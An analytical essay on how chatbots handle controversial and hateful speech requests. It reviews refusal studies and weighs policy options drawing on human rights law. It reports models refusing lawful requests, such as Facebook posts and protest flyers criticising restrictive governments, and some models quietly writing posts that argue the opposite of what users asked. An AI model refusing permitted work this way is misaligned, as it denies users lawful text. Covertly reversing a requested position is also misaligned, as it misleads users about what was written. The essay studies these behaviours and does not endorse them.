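Protecting Jews from antisemitism is a much better reason to restrict a chatbot than protecting a president from ridicule. But both cases raise the same question of authorship. If French courts treat whatever a chatbot publishes as written by the people who run it, Turkish prosecutors could use the same reasoning to charge them with insulting Erdoğan. A company that feared such charges could easily train its model to refuse any criticism of him, and the model might then refuse users outside Turkey too.

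## What models do with controversial and hateful requests in tests

A company that fears prosecution over its chatbot's answers has a reason to train the chatbot to refuse more. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses, but some refusals are right and others are wrong. A model can make two kinds of error: a *wrongful refusal*, which denies the user lawful text that they have good reason to want, and a *harmful answer*, which helps someone attack or endanger other people. A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing all requests, or every wrongful refusal by accepting them all.

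### Lists of arguments and Facebook posts

In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The subjects included transgender athletes, reparations for racism in the United States, responsibility for the war in Ukraine, and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory.

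They counted a response as a refusal if the model rejected the request outright or contradicted it, for example by writing a post defending the policy the user wanted to attack. They counted it as an acceptance if the model did what the user asked, even if it added counterarguments. The table shows how many prompts each model accepted. The last column gives the February 2024 results for the three developers included in both tests.

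| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All 64 prompts | Same developer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
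| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Only the two Chinese models refused to list arguments, and only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. This suggests that all eight models would have answered request 1, about transgender women in sport.

The results were different for the posts, where Claude refused about 17 of the 40 and GPT-5 about 13. A developer might reasonably be more careful with text meant for the public, but Article 19 protects imparting ideas as well as receiving them, and a post about who started a war is usually far from incitement.

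Claude had changed a great deal since February 2024, when it wrote none of the requested posts. Google's model went from accepting a third of the requests to 85 percent. The comparison is not exact, because the 2024 test had only 28 prompts, but the new prompts alone are unlikely to explain such large increases.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues conclude that companies can allow more lawful expression "without compromising safety." Their results don't support the safety claim, because no prompt asked for anything a model should refuse. Grok 4 got a perfect score within about two months of Grok's antisemitic posts on X.

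The numbers are also rough, because the researchers submitted each prompt only once, and a single different answer would move a model's score for posts by 2.5 points. They tested only in English and looked only at the first reply. They used the developers' programming interfaces instead of the chatbots, although they repeated twelve prompts per model in the chatbots and found no significant difference. Many of the topics did not involve hatred of a group, so Claude's 42 percent refusal rate for posts does not measure how often it refuses to write offensive speech.

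### Posts that argued the opposite

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University ran a larger test, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, for The Future of Free Speech (2025). To avoid choosing the subjects themselves, they drew 50 headlines at random from 30 popular news sources in June 2025. They used language models to turn the headlines into 264 opinion questions, such as whether public broadcasting should keep its funding. They then asked four models to write a "yes" answer and a "no" answer to each question, plus a social media post for each side, which produced 1,056 texts per model.

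No model refused outright. But Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to check which side each post took, and found that some argued the opposite of what was requested. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each did this in 22 percent of the posts that should have argued "no." For posts that should have argued "yes," GPT-4o did so in 11 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 13 percent. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed at most 6 percent of either kind.

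Some of the reversals look political. When asked for a post blaming China for instability in the Middle East, DeepSeek defended China's conduct. GPT-4o argued for free speech principles in four of the five posts that should have argued against them, which restricted what users could write. Other reversals matter less, such as those on whether event organizers should protect people's safety, because few users need a post arguing that they shouldn't.

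GPT-4o's classifications agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time, so the difference between 2 and 6 percent may only reflect classification errors. Such errors are less likely to explain the 22 percent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek reversed only 3 or 4 percent of their direct "no" answers to the same questions, so they could usually identify which side to take, but something about the social media format made them less likely to take it.

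Greene and Shapiro found no refusals, while GPT-5 refused 20 percent of prompts in the table above. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues would have counted the reversed posts as refusals. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study defined refusal. The two studies also used different subjects and, in some cases, different models.

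A user who reads a reversed post will probably notice it, but an agent that writes and publishes hundreds of posts could spread the opposite of its user's opinion before anyone checked them.

### Criticism of foreign governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested whether models are less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It asked ten models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place, including a named leader and the government as a whole. It repeated every prompt five times and counted a flyer that praised the target or stayed neutral as a refusal.

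On average, the models refused 14 percent of these requests about the permissive places and 34 percent about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were more than eight times higher for the restrictive places. That estimate is imprecise because there were only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 27 times higher.

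Refusal rates also differed widely among models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of requests about permissive places and 59 percent about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 1 to 30 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from zero to 30. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of each kind, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, similar to their earlier pattern of refusing Facebook posts more often than lists of arguments.

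The Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai law does not apply, but Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king and mentioned the law that punishes insults to the monarchy. A protester in Brisbane could be refused help with a lawful flyer because of a Thai law that conflicts with Article 19.

The same thing could happen with national laws on hateful or offensive speech. If a model learns from news reports that people go to prison for mocking a religion, it might refuse to joke about that religion's doctrines for users in any country. The Board did not test this, but its results make the concern reasonable. Developers can limit a block to one country when they deliberately obey a blasphemy law, but not when they don't know that their model has picked up the law's restrictions.

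Nobody knows what caused the difference. The Board mentions biases in the training text, later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, and thinks several may operate together. The results for Taiwan suggest that local law does not fully explain it. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The model may treat any subject connected to China as sensitive. Researchers could investigate this by comparing versions of the same model from before and after its safety training, but outsiders seldom have access to both.

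The Board turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. People who use finished products may therefore see more refusals than the Board did.

### What models think of limits on rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge restrictions on rights, not whether they will write controversial text. GPT-4.1 generated 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The limits were mild or severe, and applied in ordinary times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. Translations brought the total to 1,152 scenarios in eight languages. Eleven models wrote a paragraph on whether each measure was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraphs from 1 (strongly rejecting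 the measure) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

Only six of the 144 original scenarios were mainly about freedom of expression. The models accepted limits on civil and political rights, which include expression, less readily than limits on economic, social and cultural rights. Samway and colleagues list property, movement and education as the rights the models limited most readily, and freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law as the rights they protected most. Expression is in neither list, so it presumably falls between them.

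The findings about rights in general matter for speech too. Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most extreme case, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted severe restrictions more readily when the scenario mentioned an emergency, especially a natural disaster.

Standing instructions also had a large effect. When Samway and colleagues told the models to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B's average approached the maximum of 5, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 2.4 in English. A product with similar instructions may therefore give users a very different view of censorship from the one the developer tested.

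Such answers are hard to rate consistently. Two people who rated 100 of them gave the same score only 56 percent of the time, though their scores rarely differed by more than a point. A model's stated view of restrictions also may not predict what it will write. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed limits on rights less readily than a small group of human raters, but it refused more requests for lawful Facebook posts than any other model except Alibaba's.

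### Violent and discriminatory answers

None of these researchers set out to measure how often models write racist jokes or leaflets calling for ethnic violence, so there is less direct evidence on harmful answers. The closest figures come from the Oversight Board, which also asked its ten models to justify or satirize violence against political leaders and institutions. The models refused 94 percent of these requests about permissive places and 92 percent of those about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused much less often than the others, at 72 and 73 percent.

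The targets were governments, so these rates do not measure how models respond to requests for hate speech. Not every accepted request led to a harmful answer. Gemini 3 Flash supplied 46 percent of the requested justifications, and some drew on philosophical arguments about tyranny and the right to revolution that students discuss in political theory courses.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models' answers conflict with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the researchers put 1,124 questions to ChatGPT 5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qatari model Fanar 2. Of the questions, 335 concerned the three articles on equality and discrimination. By the researchers' count, Grok's answers conflicted with those articles 36 percent of the time, Gemini's 30 percent, Fanar's 9 percent and ChatGPT's 4 percent.

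The researchers wrote the questions to provoke failures, so the models would probably do better in everyday use. The two people who wrote the questions also judged the answers, and some of their judgments are debatable. For example, they asked whether police should patrol certain neighborhoods more heavily based on crime statistics. ChatGPT answered yes, but said the patrols should build trust and protect residents from harassment. Raad and colleagues classified this answer as conflicting with the right to equality, arguing that heavier policing produces more arrests, which then seem to justify the policing. That is a serious argument, but many people who oppose discrimination would give the same answer as ChatGPT.

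The more useful finding is that the models rarely rejected equality openly. Most of the answers the researchers objected to used neutral language about efficiency or risk to defend unequal treatment. A filter that looks for slurs would miss these answers. But an argument for ranking workers by output does not advocate hatred of anyone, so a high score for discrimination in this test doesn't show that a model produces incitement.

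Older models sometimes endorsed cruder prejudices. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave multiple-choice questions from an international survey of values to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen. Some models agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less typical of rich Western democracies, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights. The difference is small, and choosing a sexist survey answer is much less serious than writing a text to stir up hatred of women.

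Researchers who measure free expression and those who measure prejudice could score the same answer in opposite ways. In some prompts, Greene and Shapiro asked for posts claiming that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. The models sometimes wrote the opposite. Greene and Shapiro counted this as a restriction on expression, but a researcher looking for hateful output would count a post defending bisexual people as a success. For "yes" posts on LGBT subjects in general, GPT-4o reversed 33 percent, DeepSeek 27 percent, and Grok and Gemini 13 percent each. Since a company has no duty to write a hostile post, the law alone doesn't make reversing one an error.

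### What a test of both errors would need

A test can show, at most, whether a model's answers fit the Covenant's standards for speech, and to do so it must include both lawful and hateful requests. A model that accepted everything would pass a test made up only of lawful requests, and one that refused to discuss religion or ethnicity at all would pass a test made up only of hateful ones.

The Oversight Board's data gives some idea of what a combined test could show. Gemini 3 Pro refused 96 percent of violent requests but only 1 percent of critical requests about permissive places, so a model can evidently separate the two. It did worse on restrictive places, where it refused 30 percent of the criticism. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to criticize a government, but they were also the most willing to justify or satirize violence, which looks like a trade-off between the two errors.

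A test of hateful requests could use matched pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for a post arguing against immigration from certain countries, and the other might ask for a post that calls for attacks on immigrants from those countries. To score well on both, a model would have to accept the first request and refuse the second. Researchers could repeat each pair for several groups to check whether the model protects some more than others.

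The prompts would also need facts about the six Rabat factors, which a one-line request rarely includes. A researcher could keep the requested text the same and change one fact, such as whether a speech is for a play or for a rally outside a mosque. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would be responding only to the requested text.

Human rights lawyers should decide which answers are correct before the test, and the researchers should publish the lawyers' disagreements. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for the right to water. Human rights experts reviewed most of the scenarios, and the models had to identify the problem, find the relevant law, apply it and suggest remedies. But two people who rated 40 of the suggested remedies agreed on which were good enough barely more often than chance would predict.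 Agreeing on answers about speech would be at least as difficult. For some requests, such as the demeaning joke in request 3, the experts might conclude that human rights law permits either answer. Neither answer should then count as an error, though researchers could still check whether a model treats jokes about different groups alike.

Recording only whether a model accepted or refused a request is too crude. A model may write a milder text than the user asked for, with or without telling them. It may also change its answer later in the conversation or when the user switches languages. A good test would record these differences and run each prompt several times, both in the finished chatbot and through the programming interface.

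Researchers would have to repeat the test often. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, as well as the later versions that the Oversight Board tested in March 2026. By December 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.2 and Google offered Gemini 4. Results for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, stay relevant for longer because people can keep running their own copies.

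The error rates for refusing lawful requests and for writing incitement should also stay separate. Suppose a test has equal numbers of lawful requests and requests for incitement. A model that refuses 20 percent of the lawful requests and writes no incitement has an overall error rate of 10 percent, and so does a model that refuses no lawful requests but writes 20 percent of the inciting texts. The second model's errors are more serious because they might help someone drive a family from its home, while the first model's mostly send frustrated users to another chatbot.

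## Ways to decide the requests that the treaty leaves open

To count a refusal as an error, someone has to decide what the model should have done, and the Covenant doesn't settle that for a lot of offensive text. It probably doesn't require states to prohibit the private ethnic joke in request 3, but it doesn't clearly forbid a company from refusing to write it. Human rights law weighs against refusing the immigration post in request 2, but a developer still has to decide how harsh the post may be. Two developers could therefore handle both requests differently without either ignoring the Covenant.

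### Does human rights law constrain a company?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) that human rights law is too indeterminate to settle most hard questions about social media rules. Her test is whether consulting the law would make a company's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a policy that the company would not have adopted anyway. In easy cases it would not, since Facebook doesn't need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. In hard cases, states disagree and courts interpret the same rights differently, so a company can usually choose among several policies that all respect rights.

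One of Douek's examples is Holocaust denial, which Facebook allowed for years despite public anger. Evelyn Aswad, whose three-step procedure Kaye adopted, argued that human rights law could have given the company the justification it was struggling to find for this policy, since General Comment 34 rejects laws that punish opinions about history. But Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, and Twitter followed within days. The ban may also be defensible because, as Douek points out, the reasons for stopping a state from imposing an official history may not apply to a platform, which doesn't criminalize speech.

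If the law supports either policy, a company can choose one for commercial reasons and then present it as respect for human rights. Douek compares this to "bluewashing," in which firms use their links with the United Nations to distract from poor records. She cites researchers who studied how Facebook wrote its rules and did not see staff refer to specific human rights norms, although the company had said its standards were based on them. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, adds that the human rights approach shifts power to experts "under the illusion of empowering the people."

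Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, replies that indeterminacy is found in other fields too. International law develops through interpretation, which has, for instance, gradually lowered the threshold for what counts as torture or inhuman treatment. In her view, human rights law offers a language and a framework for working out answers, even if it doesn't already contain them.

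Under that framework, a developer whose model refuses to write the ethnic joke still has to state an aim, explain how refusing serves it and consider milder means. If the developer can't do this, its rule is weak, even if another developer could defend the same refusal with better reasons.

Douek partly agrees. She values structured public reasoning even when it doesn't determine the result, but she points out that constitutional courts in many countries use similar tests, so a company deserves little credit for taking its version from the Covenant. She is right about the credit, but for a user who wants to challenge a refusal, the test's origin matters much less than whether the company has published reasons the user can dispute.

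### Six candidate rules

A developer still needs a rule for choosing between policies it could justify. The table compares six possible rules, assuming that nothing in the conversation suggests a plan to harm anyone.

| Rule | Private ethnic joke | Immigration post | Who gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only what Article 20(2) covers | Write it | Write it unless it amounts to incitement | Users with unpopular opinions or crude humor | Groups that face lawful contempt |
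| Follow the law where the user is | Usually write it | Depends on the country and wording | National legislatures | Users who live under repressive laws |
| Apply the strictest national law everywhere | Refuse if any country punishes such jokes | Probably refuse | Companies that want one worldwide product | Users in every less restrictive country |
| Follow the developer's published values | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Users who share those values | Users who don't, if they have few alternatives |
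| Let users or businesses choose above a fixed floor | Write it if the floor and settings allow | Write it unless a business has turned off political posts | Users and businesses with different needs | People whom the text targets |
| Follow rules from public deliberation | Probably refuse | Unclear | People with widely shared views | Dissenters, and everyone the developer didn't consult |

A developer that refuses **only what Article 20(2) covers** gives users the most freedom, but it applies a threshold for state prohibition to a product. Its model would write hate speech against disabled people and other groups that the article leaves out, as well as bullying messages. Douek describes the same problem for platforms, where human rights law would protect most spam, nudity and bullying from a government ban, but a platform that had to carry all of it might become unusable. Facebook, for example,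 removed 35.7 million pieces of adult nudity in one quarter of 2020.

**Following local law** accommodates democracies that disagree about speech for reasons of history and culture. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, whom Douek quotes, saw "very little to say in favor of a single global rule for Internet speech." But local law rarely covers a joke in a private chat, so a model that followed this rule would usually write the joke. The developer must also decide which laws to obey. Douek asks how a company can tell a legitimate local exception, perhaps Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, from censorship that it should resist. A developer that obeyed every law would help governments punish people who mock a president. The rule also depends on the user's location, but a post written in Texas can immediately reach readers in Berlin.

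The rule of applying **the strictest law everywhere** is the hardest to defend. It would combine one country's blasphemy law with another's ban on insulting the king, producing a code stricter than any single country's. It might even be impossible to follow. If one country punished people for denying a genocide and another for affirming it, the chatbot could not discuss the event at all. The rule also lets governments control the speech of people who can't vote them out. A company could still adopt something like it by accident, as the Oversight Board's results on Thailand's monarchy suggest.

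Under **published values**, a comedy app could write the ethnic joke and a homework tutor could refuse it. Douek thinks some variety among platforms is desirable, and OpenAI argues that publishing its rules gives people a "public reference point" for criticizing them. This approach works less well when a few companies dominate the market. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*, imagines Google's Gemini steering Gmail users toward particular viewpoints, or Microsoft's Copilot doing so in Word. If both refused to help with the immigration post, a user would be refused in both Gmail and Word. Publishing the rule lets that user complain about it but gives them no power to change it.

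Calvet-Bademunt suggests that companies set a minimum standard and let users choose filters above it. These **adjustable limits** spare users the jokes they don't want, but don't protect the people the jokes demean. An employer or school may also choose the filters for its employees or students.

The main weakness of adjustable limits is that someone still has to decide which restrictions nobody can turn off. If those restrictions cover only incitement, any user can choose the Article 20 rule. If they cover demeaning jokes, the settings make no difference to request 3.

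### Asking the public

**Public deliberation** might give the floor more legitimacy than a company's own judgment would. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried this with 1,002 American adults. They chose participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

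The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant proposals and hateful or offensive statements, leaving 275 statements. They then divided the participants into two opinion groups based on how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that did. The cutoff was about 0.723, so a statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with would narrowly miss it, with a score of 0.72. A statement that 95 percent of one group and half of the other agreed with would score only 0.475.

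The final list contained 75 principles. Several opposed hatred, including instructions to choose the response that "least encourages hatred or bigotry" and the one that "least promotes hate speech or harmful ideologies." The researchers had offered participants a statement that the AI should protect free speech even when faced with offensive content, but it did not reach the final list. The list mentioned freedom only in general terms, though another principle favored open conversation "without filter." Anthropic's constitution at the time did include a principle on freedom of expression.

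A model that followed the public list would probably refuse the ethnic joke. The immigration post is harder because the list includes principles in favor of information that reflects all sides, but also principles in favor of accepting people of all religions and against "extreme beliefs." Huang and colleagues did not ask participants to rank the principles and left such trade-offs to the model.

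The researchers trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. The public model more often answered factual questions that some people find controversial, such as whether the moon landing was fake, but it also more often declined to give opinions on political questions. A model that declines to give its own opinion may still draft a user's post, so this result doesn't show what the model would do with request 2.

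*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because the scoring method let either opinion group block a statement that the other liked. But the groups consisted of people who voted alike, so a small ethnic or religious minority spread across both could not block anything. The researchers also couldn't include race when they balanced the sample. The scoring method treats permissions and prohibitions alike, so a right to say unpopular things needs broad support to get onto the list, even though it matters most to people with unpopular views.

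Consulting people in more countries would probably not remove such disagreements. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. When a model applied the company's rules to the same answers, its results matched the participants' preferences about 80 percent of the time. The mismatches were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledged that participants also disagreed with one another, and that no single default will satisfy everyone where values or cultures differ. The company made the final decision, adopting some of the resulting proposals and rejecting or postponing others.

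In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the reasons behind such preferences. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favored a clear moral objection to discrimination, but they also favored a neutral, nonjudgmental tone. Under the researchers' shorter list of compatible criteria, which included neither, the model should challenge the stereotype and warn about legal risks. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Anyone who turns conflicting public opinions into a usable rule has to leave some of them out.

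### Equal standing and political voice

People often choose among these rules based on what they think hate speech does to its targets. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, argues that it attacks people's standing as equal members of society. He says hate speech laws protect a public good, the assurance that everyone can live without fear of discrimination or violence. A poster calling a minority subhuman can weaken that assurance even if nobody who reads it attacks anyone, because members of the minority see it on their way to work and wonder how many of their neighbors agree.

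Waldron does not think the law should protect people from offense. For example, he would not legally restrict a newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist, according to NYU Law's *The Harm in Hate Speech*, a summary of his 2012 book. He would mainly regulate hatred that people print, publish or otherwise make visible, according to Harvard Law School's *In three-part Holmes Lecture, Waldron seeks to uphold individual dignity*.

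Waldron's argument therefore gives little support to a law against the private joke. A developer could extend it by arguing that members of an ethnic group lose some assurance when they know that a popular chatbot will demean them for anyone who asks. This is plausible, but it goes beyond his concern with what people can see around them. How the argument applies to the immigration post depends on the wording. A claim that all believers are criminals damages the standing of existing citizens, while a demand to admit fewer people leaves it intact, at least formally. Believers already living in the country may reasonably find the difference smaller than the author does.

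The best reply to Waldron is that a ban can hide hatred without reducing it. If people know that the law keeps hateful posters off the walls, they can infer less from clean walls about what their neighbors think. Defenders of bans can answer that the law itself provides some reassurance, because it shows that the state takes the minority's side. That answer is more convincing for a law that a parliament has passed than for a chatbot's refusal, which shows only what a company has decided.

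The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to hate speech bans for a different reason. He argued that democracy requires each citizen to have a voice as well as a vote, so a majority can fairly impose a law on its opponents only if they have had a chance to argue against it. If a country silences racists and then enforces antidiscrimination laws against them, it weakens its claim that they should accept those laws. In *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, Weinstein (2017) calls the speech bans "upstream" and the antidiscrimination laws "downstream." He argues that the bans can seriously damage, and sometimes destroy, the legitimacy of the downstream laws as applied to people the bans prevented from objecting.

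Waldron (2009), in *Libel and Legitimacy*, accepts that hate speech laws stop people from publishing things they want others to read, so the question is how much political voice those people lose. A narrow ban leaves a landlord free to argue that the government should repeal its housing discrimination law, as long as he doesn't call his prospective tenants vermin. This is the most convincing answer to Dworkin, but it fails if officials interpret the ban so broadly that the landlord can't safely make the argument at all. Waldron has also suggested, with some hesitation, that mature democracies have already settled the question of racial equality, but recent politics in many of them makes that hard to accept.

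Dworkin's argument is weaker against a developer than against a state, because a user can write the post without the chatbot. It hardly applies to the joke, which is not an attempt to influence legislation. But it is a reason not to refuse the immigration post, and it would be a stronger one if most people wrote their political messages with the same few models. A model that wrote the post without abusing believers, and told the user that it had left such abuse out, would partly satisfy both philosophers.

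### Do bans reduce violence?

Many people would change their minds about hate speech bans if they knew whether the bans prevented attacks. Comparing countries with and without bans can't easily show this. Governments may pass such laws in response to rising violence, and police forces differ in how they record hate crimes. A country with a ban may also spend more on policing or education, which makes the ban's effect hard to isolate.

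Historical examples have the same problem. Germany's prosecutions before the Nazis came to power, which Justice McLachlin cited in *Keegstra*, are good evidence that prosecuting hate speech doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that it had no effect, since nobody can observe the same years without the prosecutions. Opponents of bans have the same difficulty proving their claim that prosecution can create martyrs or push people from speech toward violence.

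A more useful study would compare similar towns before and after a change in enforcement, and check whether attacks fell or speakers moved elsewhere. Even a clear result would not transfer directly to chatbots, because a prosecution can send a speaker to prison and warn others, while a refusal usually leaves users free to write the text themselves. A developer that says it refuses private jokes to prevent violence needs evidence about the effect of refusals. Waldron's argument doesn't depend on such evidence, because he holds that hate speech damages people's standing whether or not violence follows.

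### One written rule, several readings

Under any approach, a developer normally has to put its rule into words that a model can apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models apply such rules. The study adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to clearly recognize the right to equality and protection against discrimination, this happened in more than 85 percent of the conversations.

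The readers in this experiment were models, so people might agree more or less often. Some of the disagreement may come from conversations in which equality never came up. A response about fixing a bicycle, for example, doesn't discriminate against anyone or "clearly recognize" a right to equality.

The researchers then gave a single model twelve different instructions for reading a rule, which they adapted from the methods that American lawyers use to interpret statutes. One told the model to read narrowly and keep close to the text, while another told it to read broadly in light of the rule's purpose. They measured disagreement among the twelve readings by *entropy*. For a yes-or-no judgment, where *p* is the share of readings that find a response compliant, the formula is:

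*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The result is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they divide evenly. A split of eleven to one gives about 0.41.

One rule required responses to respect freedom of thought, opinion, expression and religion, among other freedoms. Its average entropy was 0.317. The researchers had a model rewrite the rule to prohibit content that violates those freedoms, and the average entropy fell to 0.051. They selected rewrites that most of their seven human reviewers did not consider a substantial change in meaning.

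For requests like these, however, the change matters a lot. A reader of the original wording could argue that refusing to write the immigration post fails to respect the user's freedom of expression. Under the new wording, a one-sentence refusal easily complies because nothing in it violates anyone's freedom. The rule now requires less, which may be part of the reason that readings of it agree more. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule's meaning and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that the rule still matches its author's intent.

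A developer could also reduce disagreement by writing more specific instructions. It could tell the model to write posts that argue for limiting immigration by religion but to leave out claims that believers are criminals, and to refuse jokes that demean an ethnic group, even in private chats. Different readers would probably apply these instructions more consistently than a general rule about equality. But the developer would have to decide how to handle both requests before writing the instructions.

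Telling models how to read a rule has a similar effect. When He and colleagues gave all five models the same reading method, disagreement usually fell across the five rules they tested. With a broad reading of "protection against discrimination," a model might refuse the immigration post because the policy treats people differently by religion. With a narrow reading, it might write the post because a proposal to change the law doesn't itself deny anyone protection. A developer that chooses the reading is therefore also deciding which requests the model will fulfill.
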